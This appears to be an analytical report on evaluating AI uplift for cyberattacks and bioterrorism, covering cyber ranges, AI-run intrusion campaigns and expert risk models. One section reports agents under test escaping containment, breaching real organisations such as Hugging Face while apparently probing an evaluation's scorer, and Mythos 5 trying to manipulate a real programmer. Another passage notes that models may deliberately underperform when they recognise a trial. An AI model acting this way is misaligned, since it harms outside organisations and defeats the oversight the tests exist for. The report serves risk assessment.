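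The jump from no successes to only successes makes the improvement look more abrupt than it may have been. When the test is a single network, a model that has just reached the required level can go from always failing to always succeeding. A varied set of targets shows more gradual improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, reports results on current commercial software and hardware with no planted weakness. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a large gain that still left more than a third of the easy tasks unsolved.

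Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company network in several ways. Its machines had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders. AISI had switched off one protective feature that did not work properly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, though they still had no passwords. AISI described this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). It plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately.

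Other differences could make the range harder to attack than a real network. Real networks accumulate old machines, forgotten accounts and connections to suppliers. These may confuse an attacker, but they also offer ways in that a newly built range doesn't have. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British organisations' networks on their own. He also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

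AISI calls its results a minimum, because the models could do better with a larger budget, better software around them or a human guide. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Zero Energy was therefore saturated the first time AISI used it. AISI's shorter puzzles had reached a similar point in May, when the newest models were solving nearly all of the longest ones and AISI could no longer measure the models' limit. In February, AISI had estimated that the puzzles models could solve 80% of the time were doubling in length every 4.7 months, measured by how long an expert would need. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports AISI's concern that models may overtake new ranges before AISI has finished building them.

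### Alarms and the time to respond

The absence of defenders matters most when an attack is slow. Suppose that an attack sets off an alarm at the start, and that defenders are equally likely to stop it in any hour after that. If they take $m$ hours on average, the chance that an attack lasting $t$ hours finishes in time is

$$e^{-t/m}$$

The table applies this to the two medians from Zero Energy and to a three-hour attack. The response times are invented.

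| Length of the attack | Defenders take 24 hours on average | Defenders take 4 hours on average |
|---|---|---|
| 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra) | 17% | Under 0.01% |
| 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 53% | 2% |
| 3 hours | 88% | 47% |

Both models had a 100% success rate on the range, but that rate doesn't show how they would perform against a team that responds to the attack. If the team needed a day to respond, the newer model would succeed three times as often as the older one because it is faster. If the team needed four hours, neither model would usually succeed.

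Real attackers have already reached the third row. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that connects AI models to hacking tools. ARTEX appeared that July, and its creator said it was meant only for authorised security testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The activity is conspicuous enough to set off alarms, but it may be over before defenders can respond.

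The formula leaves out a model's ability to slow down and avoid notice. If a range doesn't penalise alarms, the model has no reason to avoid setting them off, so evaluators can't tell whether it could. AISI has taken one step towards testing this by having several models attack a staging copy of its own systems, with the same detection tools as the real ones. AISI reports that every model found weaknesses worth fixing. Running Zero Energy against a human security team would go further, since the team could isolate machines, change passwords and mislead the intruder.

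### Choosing tests by what attacks cost

Developers need a way to decide which of an attack's many stages matter. Google DeepMind proposed one in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that the main danger is a sharp drop in the time, money or expertise needed for stages that used to require a lot, so it looks for the stage where a model would save an attacker the most.

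The researchers chose seven common types of cyberattack from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks, along with records of conventional intrusions. They divided each type into seven stages, from studying the target to achieving the attacker's final goal. They then used incident records and a survey of experts to identify the stages that took the most effort, and treated these as the bottlenecks to test. Ideally, each test would measure how much time or skill the model saved, and the results would be combined into a score for the whole attack. The method resembles a consumer price index, with typical attacks in place of groceries.

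The time a model saves an attacker depends on which stage of the intrusion it speeds up. Suppose, as an invented example, that an intrusion takes specialists 200 hours: 100 to find a way in, 60 to move through the network, 20 to choose the target and 20 to use what they have stolen. A model that halves the first stage cuts the total by 25%, while one that halves the last stage cuts it by only 5%, even if its score on that stage is just as high. Once a model can do the first two stages in almost no time, 40 hours of human work remain, and further improvement at hacking saves the attacker very little time.

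Estimating cost works better for cyberattacks than the essential-part argument does. Skilled people can already carry out almost every stage, so a model rarely removes an absolute barrier, but it can make an attack cheap enough to repeat. However, a cost estimate leaves out the chance of being caught, and even a cheap attack isn't worth launching if defenders always stop it. It also doesn't show how many more attacks would follow if the cost fell. Estimating that requires a numerical risk model or a record of what attackers do.

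Google DeepMind had proposed measuring the cost a model saves an attacker, but its first results gave only the share of puzzles a model solved. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 existing puzzles matched to the bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now long obsolete, solved 11 of them, with a limit of 30 commands per puzzle. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at tasks about avoiding detection and attribution, but in only about 6% of attempts at exploiting weaknesses. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that evaluators had concentrated on exploitation and neglected stages such as evasion, where AI showed more promise. AISI's ranges still leave much of that gap because they don't penalise a model for being detected.

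They also judged that AI in early 2025 mainly increased the speed and scale of attacks and did not make new kinds of attack possible. Later events allow a partial check of that judgement.

### What people still did in AI-run campaigns

In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on an espionage campaign that it called GTG-1002 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to HSToday's summary of the report, *Chinese State Hackers Weaponized AI to Launch Dozens of Autonomous Cyberattacks*, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, including exploring networks, breaking into them and extracting data. People stepped in at four to six decision points per target.

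If the share of the work is also the share of human time saved, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many organisations, which fits the prediction about scale. But people still chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude, and a count of decisions per target includes neither task. Anthropic could also see only what went through its own product, so Claude's true share would be smaller if the attackers did other work elsewhere.

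A year later the same division of labour appeared with other models. The security company CrowdStrike found that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had used ARTEX, running mostly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes how a human operator picked the targets and set the goals while the model selected the commands. The operator also intervened at difficult points, and in one case supplied old leaked data about the target, which the model then used.

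How well the campaign worked depends on what counts as success. CrowdStrike's report confirmed activity inside nine organisations, under 5% of the targets. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) adds that the company told another outlet that about 140 had been compromised, though it had only moderate confidence in some of those cases. On a cyber range, the testers define success, but investigators of a real campaign have to reconstruct the outcome from traces and may never learn the attacker's goal.

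These cases allow some direct comparisons with ranges. In a single Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and results were still improving at that limit. The two counts may not measure the same thing, since agents often read the same text repeatedly, but the attackers' token budget was probably much larger. CrowdStrike also counted more than 1,500 commands an hour with ARTEX, against about 40 for a person typing. At that rate, an agent would reach Gemini's limit of 30 commands per puzzle in little more than a minute.

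In another campaign, against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, attackers broke in by hand, explored for about a day, and then paused for two weeks. They then installed a system run by an AI model, which took three to four days to gain control of the network's administrator accounts. A range that starts inside the network reproduces the model's part of this attack but omits the manual break-in and exploration.

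The real campaigns support the view that AI has mostly made existing methods faster and cheaper. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the NCSC's finding that attackers using AI were exploiting familiar weaknesses with abilities that ordinary attackers already had, but with greater speed and persistence and at lower cost. In iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, a Google analyst said there was no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement.

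That doesn't contradict the results on Zero Energy, where AISI saw models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools. The attackers mostly used cheaper models than those AISI tested, and AISI had removed the safeguards from its versions. The NCSC expects models with published weights to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, given a usual lag of four to six months. Today's intrusions can therefore be used to check older range results, while the latest range results are closer to a forecast of future intrusions. For a fairer comparison, testers could run ARTEX with the DeepSeek models that attackers prefer on varied ranges, and compare its speed and points of failure with records of real intrusions.

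An intrusion can also fall far short of a catastrophe. In November 2026, a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, to take some services offline. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, though investigators had not confirmed this. Pylas (2026) reports in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* that payments continued as normal and that the department had found no evidence of compromised personal data. A cyber range that ends when the model gains control of the network would not show whether an attack would stop payments.

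### Models under test that reached real organisations

In 2026, several models attacked real systems during evaluations that were supposed to stay contained. These cases are unusual evidence because each run began as a simulation and went on to affect real systems.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to a production database (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in a cyber evaluation had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Hugging Face noticed and disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

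Anthropic disclosed later that month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. According to ITPro, four versions of Claude breached outside systems. Meta and Google have each disclosed one escape from a test environment, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, which does not necessarily mean that the agents broke in. Irregular ran the tests in several of the cases.

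AISI gave agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that some of them then took sustained action against real people and organisations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI made 122 attempts on two ranges with seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the attempts (about 8%). In one case, Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real programmer. AISI kept internet access off when it tested Zero Energy.

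The breaches show that models can attack real systems, not only the artificial targets that testers prepare for them. Nobody had planted a weakness at Hugging Face for a model to find, and the company had a commercial interest in keeping intruders out. A contained test provides a smaller example. While trying to exploit known flaws in real software, Astra found and used two previously unknown ones, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the maintainers.

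Estimating how often range results carry over to real systems is much harder. Calculating a rate requires counting failures as well as successes, and developers have mostly published the cases where something went wrong. If agents tried 20 outside systems and breached three, their success rate was 15%, but if they tried 2,000 it was 0.15%. The targets weren't a random sample either. The agents reached systems that were connected to the test or useful for completing it, and nobody had selected those systems for strong defences. Configuration mistakes also often gave the agents access to the outside world, which an attacker with an ordinary internet connection would already have.

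The incidents also differ from the usual threat scenario in motive. No person had decided to attack Hugging Face, so the breach doesn't show how much the models would have helped someone who had. The breach may understate that help, because an attacker could direct the agents to valuable targets and tell them to stay hidden. It may also overstate the help, because few criminals could run more than a thousand agents using an unreleased model without its safeguards.

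None of the disclosed cases caused a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence about the worst outcome, since the agents weren't trying to cause one and their developers stopped them once they found out. The cases do show that a test's isolation from the internet affects what it measures. If a cyber range is connected to the internet by mistake, its results may reflect answers or tools from outside, which its designers didn't intend to measure. Closing the range off completely prevents this, but it also removes the public information that a real attacker would use.

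### How much carries over to biology

Cyber evidence has some relevance to the steps in biology that are done on a computer. A model that keeps track of a 32-step attack, detects its own errors and builds missing tools may use similar abilities to design a DNA sequence or analyse data. ABC-Bench tests such steps directly, and the real intrusions make it more plausible that success on them would carry over to messier conditions. The intrusions don't help show whether a person could carry out the physical work, which the wet-lab trials test.

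Much of the models' success in computer security depends on fast feedback. A computer accepts or rejects a command within seconds, and the model can try something else at once. Cells may take days to show that something has gone wrong, and the reason may remain unclear. Suppose that a step has a 1% chance of success on each independent try. With 500 tries, which ARTEX could make in 20 minutes, the chance of at least one success is

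$$1 - 0.99^{500} = 0.99$$

while a beginner who manages one try a week for eight weeks has a chance of

$$1 - 0.99^{8} = 0.08$$

The model holds the same information in both cases. Each biological attempt uses up materials that someone must buy, store and handle, and each purchase gives a supplier or the police another chance to notice.

Automated laboratories would weaken the physical barrier if they let a model run many experiments at once. Cells would still take as long to grow, so the number of experiments could rise faster than the speed of learning from them. How closely biology comes to resemble computer security will therefore depend partly on who can use these laboratories and what checks their operators make.

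Defence also looks harder in biology. A software company can fix a flaw and send the update to millions of machines, and the NCSC now urges organisations to install such fixes within hours. Two British government pilot schemes have used AI to find and repair more than 1,000 weaknesses in official systems. A known method of attack can therefore quickly become less useful, and a range result from September may be out of date by December. Nobody can immunise a population within hours. A successful biological attack might be much harder to carry out than an intrusion and still do far more damage before anyone could stop it.

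Cyberattacks are also frequent enough for defenders to learn from them, unlike biological attacks. CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month ended. Some of the increase may reflect better detection of ARTEX, but with counts of that size, defenders can spot a trend within weeks and identify which cyber range results were misleading.

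## Expert forecasts and probability models of the whole pathway

Nobody can run a whole biological attack as an experiment, and real attacks are too rare to give a success rate. Researchers who want to quantify the risk ask experts on parts of the pathway for estimates and combine them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assesses power plants partly in this way, which *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites as a precedent for AI. The US government also tried this approach on bioterrorism long before ChatGPT was released.

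### Trees and networks

An event tree starts from one event, such as a group's decision to attack, and branches forward through what could happen next. Analysts give each branch a probability, and multiplying along a path gives the chance of reaching its end. A fault tree works back from the catastrophe. Where several events must all happen to cause it, analysts join them with an AND and multiply their probabilities. Where any one of them is enough, they use an OR. Suppose that an attacker can enter a network with a stolen password, which works 30% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. If the attacker can try both and the results are independent, the chance of getting in is

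$$0.3 + 0.2 - (0.3 \times 0.2) = 0.44$$

Fixing the flaw reduces this only to 0.3.

Both kinds of tree are poorly suited to cases where one fact affects many steps at once. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with an arrow from each quantity to those that depend on it. When analysts learn the value of one quantity, they update the probabilities of the others. They enter a benchmark score, an AI model's result on a standard test, as a known value with arrows to the steps where the tested ability would help.

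As an invented example, take an attack with five steps and an AI model that is equally likely to be strong or weak. With a strong model, the attacker passes each step 60% of the time, and with a weak one 20% of the time. The average is 40%, and multiplying five averages gives a 1% chance of completing the attack. But the model is either strong at every step or weak at every step, so the correct figure is nearly four times as high:

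$$0.5 \times 0.6^5 + 0.5 \times 0.2^5 = 0.039$$

If a good benchmark score then raises the probability that the model is strong from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing the attack rises to 7%. But the score is not evidence about whether 60% is the right figure for a strong model. Someone, usually an expert, has to supply that number.

### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

A presidential directive of 2004 required the US Department of Homeland Security to assess biological threats every two years. The department's first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006, ranked 28 agents by risk, 27 of them natural and one a drug-resistant form of anthrax. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the method. Dozens of weapons experts gave probabilities for the events on a large event tree, such as terrorists choosing a particular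 target, choosing a particular agent and acquiring it. Disease simulations then estimated the casualties at the end of each path.

The department asked the National Research Council to review the assessment, and Parnell and his four co-authors sat on the review committee. In its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), the committee found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted results, and calculations far more detailed than the data could support. The disease simulations needed values that nobody had measured, even for anthrax, so analysts had to fill the gaps with broad assumptions. Parnell and colleagues describe the result as an illusion of precision.

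The committee's deeper objection was that experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices as they would to an earthquake or a reactor failure. Terrorists choose whatever best serves their aims, and they choose again when defences change. Suppose experts put the chance of an attacker using agent A at 60%, agent B at 30% and agent C at 10%, and that an attack with each would kill 1,000, 800 and 700 people respectively. A new vaccine then cuts deaths from agent A to 100.

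| Assumption about the attacker | Expected deaths before the vaccine | Expected deaths after it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses with fixed probabilities | 910 | 370 | 59% |
| Always chooses the deadliest agent | 1,000 | 800 | 20% |

An official who relied on the fixed probabilities would think the vaccine is three times as effective against an attacker who adapts as it really is. An AI company would make the same mistake if it counted every dangerous request its safeguards block as an attack prevented, overlooking the people who then turn to another company's model or to one with published weights.

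Parnell and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, from the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argue that experts beforehand would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its choosing airliners, so multiplying these by the number of deaths would have produced a risk that looked insignificant. That is true of a single path through the tree, but the total risk is the sum over all paths. If attackers are certain to strike one of 100 equally likely targets, each target has a 1% chance of being hit, and the chance of an attack is still 100%. Officials would miss the danger only if they looked at the paths one at a time and dismissed each of them.

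The committee recommended methods that calculate the attackers' best choice instead of taking its probability as an input. In one, the defender invests in visible protection, the attacker responds, and the defender then limits the damage. This deals with the vaccine problem, but it assumes that attackers recognise their best option. For groups as careless as Aum Shinrikyo, some randomness in the attacker's choices is realistic, and the truth probably lies between the two rows of the table.

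The Department of Homeland Security replied that future assessments would adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", which left the department to decide which recommendations met those criteria.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

A forecaster can also skip the tree and estimate the final probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such estimates for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The panel had 46 specialists in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting political events. Of the specialists, 59% claimed expertise in both subjects and 78% had a doctorate.

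The institute asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked how the answer would change under 13 assumptions about what AI models could do by early 2026, and under further assumptions about safeguards.

| What the specialists were to assume | Median probability for the year |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on SecureBio's virology test | 1.5% |
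| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the lowest of these figures would mean about a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years, and the highest would mean about 14%.

The safeguards in the table's last row remove about nine tenths of the added risk. AI companies would keep their models' weights private and stop users from getting around refusals, and the law would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Because the row combines these measures, the table gives no estimate of the risk if only some of them are adopted. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, already scores far above the virologists on the text questions in SecureBio's second test. Nobody can now make that model private, but DNA suppliers can still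 screen their orders.

Most of the panel did not expect AI to match the best virologists on the test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. This doesn't mean that the risk is now 1.5%. When the forecasters imagined a model reaching this level much earlier than they expected, they may have taken it as a sign that other, more dangerous abilities would arrive early too. If so, some of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% reflected surprise about progress in general rather than the help a good virology adviser would give an attacker.

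A later survey suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimates to 1.5% when the condition came true. Parry and colleagues, also at the institute, questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about Active Site's laboratory trial, which had ended in August 2025. They also asked how likely a large human-caused outbreak was in 2028. The median answer was again 0.3%, although their definition was slightly wider, also counting outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. The new panel may not have heard about o3's result, or may have been less impressed by it than the earlier panel had expected to be. Either way, the conditional forecast was a poor guide to what forecasters would say once the condition held.

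The median also doesn't show how widely the 77 disagreed. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, at least 200 times as much. The panel's median therefore depends heavily on whom the organisers invite.

Sixty-five of the 77 answered again after learning that models had produced no clear uplift in the trial. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial were to find a fivefold uplift, with 25% of novices succeeding with a model and 5% without. In that case, the median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

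This is a useful estimate of how much a laboratory result matters for the whole pathway. If novices' attacks became five times as likely and nothing else changed, they would have to make up a share $f$ of the original risk such that

$$1 + 4f = \frac{0.7}{0.3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 0.33$$

So the answers fit the view that about a third of the risk comes from novices. The rest would come from sources that better coaching of novices doesn't affect, including accidental laboratory leaks, which the survey counted as human-caused. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, for example by expecting the uplift to shrink over the later steps, but we can't determine their reasoning from a single number for the whole pathway.

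### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, separates the parts of its estimates so that readers can dispute them individually. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, each for a particular attacker, target and method. The attackers range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a leading state agency that steals missile designs. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

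In one of the nine, a gang of about ten people encrypts a small company's files and demands a ransom. The estimates for this case in a world without useful AI are as follows.

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Gangs of this kind | 10 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% |
| Cost of each success to the victim | About $0.8 million |
| Total loss per year | About $102 million |

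SaferAI divided each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 groups by purpose, and multiplied the steps' probabilities to get the chance of success. For example, the researchers put the chance of moving from the first machine to the rest of the network at 65%. They took these probabilities from industry surveys, government warnings and past cases, and a specialist checked each risk model.

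SaferAI then linked each factor to one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. They asked experts to estimate each factor's value if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. An analyst who knows a new model's scores can then look up the matching estimate for each factor and recalculate the loss.

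One risk model needs 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors on each of five tasks, and each estimate has a best guess and a range. SaferAI invited 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They made their estimates separately, discussed them in a meeting run by superforecasters, and then revised them. A computer drew values at random from each expert's ranges thousands of times, which gave a distribution of possible losses instead of a single total. Making the estimates took so much of the experts' time that SaferAI used them only for the attack on small companies. For the other eight risk models, it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds.

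With AI models from about October 2025, the estimated loss was higher than without AI in seven of the nine cases. It rose further with a hypothetical model that could solve every task on both benchmarks. Unskilled attackers did not consistently gain more than skilled ones, and none of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every case. Small gains in several factors can multiply into a large one, as with the steps of a pathway, and a test of success rates alone would miss most of that gain.

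The seven-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because SaferAI had left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference. The largest increase was for the amateur who diverts payments by deceiving people. Neither benchmark tests deception, so this result depends almost entirely on the simulated experts' assumptions about AI-written emails. The link between benchmark and factor is also loose for the size of ransom payments, which SaferAI ties to Cybench because some Cybench puzzles involve cryptography. SaferAI concedes that payments may have little to do with either benchmark.

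The two cases in which AI seemed to reduce the loss were espionage and ransom attacks on large companies. The simulated experts had argued that current AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But part of the decrease came from the way they stated their uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI calculates an average from the lowest possible value $a$, the most likely value $m$ and the highest possible value $b$:

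$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Suppose the estimate without AI has a most likely value of 10 and a range of 0 to 100, which gives an average of 23. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely value to 12, but gives a range of only 5 to 25, so the average falls to 13. The expert judged that AI would make things worse, but the calculation gives the opposite result because the new range omits the extreme cases. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way.

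SaferAI compared simulated experts with human experts for only one of its nine risk models, the one for small companies. The two groups' probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as high. If the same is true of the other eight models, they may greatly understate the danger. The human experts weren't a reliable standard either, since one gave the same answer for every level of difficulty and another estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it.

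Even the simulated experts' ranges are wide compared with the effect of better AI. Three of their estimates for attacks on small companies are below, each with the most likely value followed by the range covering 90% of the simulated draws.

| Factor | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting into the network | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Chance of running malicious code there | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
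| Number of gangs | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |

SaferAI's framework partly answers the objection from 2008, because the number of attackers and attempts can change with AI's abilities. But attackers can't switch from one of the nine methods to another, and defenders don't respond. The risk models also assume that attackers can get around any safeguards. Once an AI model solves the hardest task on a benchmark, further improvement doesn't change the estimates, although AISI's cyber ranges show that such improvement can matter a great deal.

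### Judgements in the open

Developers publish much less of their reasoning about pathways than SaferAI does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 16% for risk identification, which covers classifying known risks, searching for unknown ones and modelling how each could lead to harm. A framework that matched the best company on each risk identification criterion would have scored only 47% on this part. These scores suggest that few companies publish pathways with every step set out, though they don't measure this directly.

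Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning. The assessment covers only what companies had published, so some may have detailed risk models that they keep private. SaferAI produced the assessment and devised the standard behind its criteria, so it has an interest in the results. But the low scores are consistent with the Frontier Model Forum's own report that developers have no agreed method for estimating risk.

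A developer could defend its silence by pointing to the weakness of the numbers. Most of the important estimates above are opinions, and multiplying them together doesn't make the result a measurement. People also tend to repeat a figure such as 1.5% without the assumptions behind it. The National Research Council's committee thought the 2006 assessment was too flawed for officials to build later ones on, even though they needed something of the kind.

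Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that verbal statements are harder to prove wrong than numerical ones. Hardly any later event could contradict a company's claim that a model would "significantly" increase attacks, but a prediction that damage will rise tenfold is clearly wrong if damage doesn't rise. A company that releases a model after a trial of one step has also made a judgement about all the other steps, even if it doesn't write that judgement down. Analysts who agree about the trial may disagree about those steps, and they would discover this only by comparing numbers.

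The reply supports publishing the estimates but gives little reason to trust the total. Murray and Barrett suggest comparing results with a limit on acceptable risk, such as a billion dollars of expected damage a year. But SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact figures from its nine cyber models. When experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, whether a model exceeds such a limit may depend on which experts took part.

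The estimates are more useful for deciding what to study next. If one uncertain step accounted for most of the spread in the total, a trial of that step would be very informative. But SaferAI found that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would leave most of the disagreement in place.

### Checking the estimates against events

A decade without a large human-caused epidemic would barely test the forecasts, because the chance of such a decade is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%. Trial results can prove forecasts wrong much sooner. Parry and colleagues compared different groups' predictions of the share of novices who would complete the core tasks in Active Site's trial.

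| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate even though they knew the most about the work, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The comparison is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists, but it is a reason to include generalists as well as specialists on such panels. The 15 most accurate forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters. It would be premature to give their estimate extra weight, because they were selected using predictions about a single trial.

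Forecasters in the institute's two surveys erred in opposite directions. They thought AI would take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, and that it would help novices in the laboratory more than it did. Such errors could offset each other and produce a reasonable estimate of the overall risk by luck, so researchers should check forecasts of the separate steps even when the total looks plausible. A repeat of the trial will provide the next chance to do this. After seeing the first result, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with access to models to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

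Cyberattacks offer more data. SaferAI checked its estimate for small companies by calculating what each gang would earn in ransoms, about $2.1 million. At the same income per person, the roughly 3,000 people in the trade would earn about $600 million a year, which Murray and colleagues compare with an industry estimate of $813 million paid worldwide in 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but it tests only the product of the factors. An estimate with half as many attempts and twice the success rate would also have passed, even though defenders would need to respond differently.

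Annual losses also vary too much to reveal a moderate effect of AI quickly. In surveys that SaferAI used, the average ransom payment rose by a factor of 2.6 in one year, and a later survey found that it had halved. Counts of attempts and records of where each attack failed would be more informative than loss figures, but victims often keep failed attacks private or never notice them. Security companies and insurers hold some of these records and could share them with researchers under confidentiality agreements.

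For individual steps, researchers could replace opinions with trials in which people attack a cyber range with and without an AI model. These trials would not cover future AI models or top state agencies, whose staff are unlikely to volunteer. Researchers could also check whether benchmark scores predict anything beyond the models already tested by giving experts only the scores and attack records available at the end of 2024 and asking them to estimate the attacks of 2025 and 2026. Human experts would have trouble ignoring what they know about those years. Simulated experts could avoid this problem if their training data ended before 2025, but the models simulating them would then be older and probably weaker.

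## How the evidence is combined in release decisions

A company about to release a model has to act on evidence that seems to conflict. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as specialists on virology questions. Novices using models of that generation answered biology questions about three and a half times as accurately as novices with only the internet. But in Active Site's laboratory trial of similar models, slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with a model than without one.

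### Why the three results are compatible

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion of controls. They find large uplift in planning, where models have reached the ceiling of the existing tests. Uplift is substantial and still rising in enhancement, where they place the virology questions. They find that uplift is low and uncertain over the whole chain. They say this is because planning mostly requires information, while the later stages depend more on materials, practical skill and getting past checks.

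Difficult physical steps explain why the absolute risk may stay low, but they don't fully explain why the laboratory uplift ratio was close to 1. If nothing else changes, an uplift ratio at one stage carries over to the whole chain, however difficult the other steps are.

The internet group may already have had most of the information it needed. If 90% of people can find a usable procedure online and 99% can with a model, the completion rate rises by only a tenth. The virology questions can't show how much people could already find online, because SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. The models also gave many participants wrong advice on the DNA task. The trial was too small to rule out that the models doubled the success rate.

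The low figure for the whole chain is uncertain because it comes mainly from Anthropic's trials, in which experts marked written protocols and nobody carried out an attack. Claude Opus 4.5's uplift ratio was slightly higher than Opus 4's and just below 2, the warning level Anthropic had set. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues warn that these differences may be noise, and that a model may deliberately underperform if it recognises a trial.

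They also doubt that the later stages will remain such strong barriers. Acquisition and delivery can each be done in several ways, so an attacker who fails with one method can try another. Laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design may also turn some physical problems into ones a computer can solve.

### A ranking of the evidence

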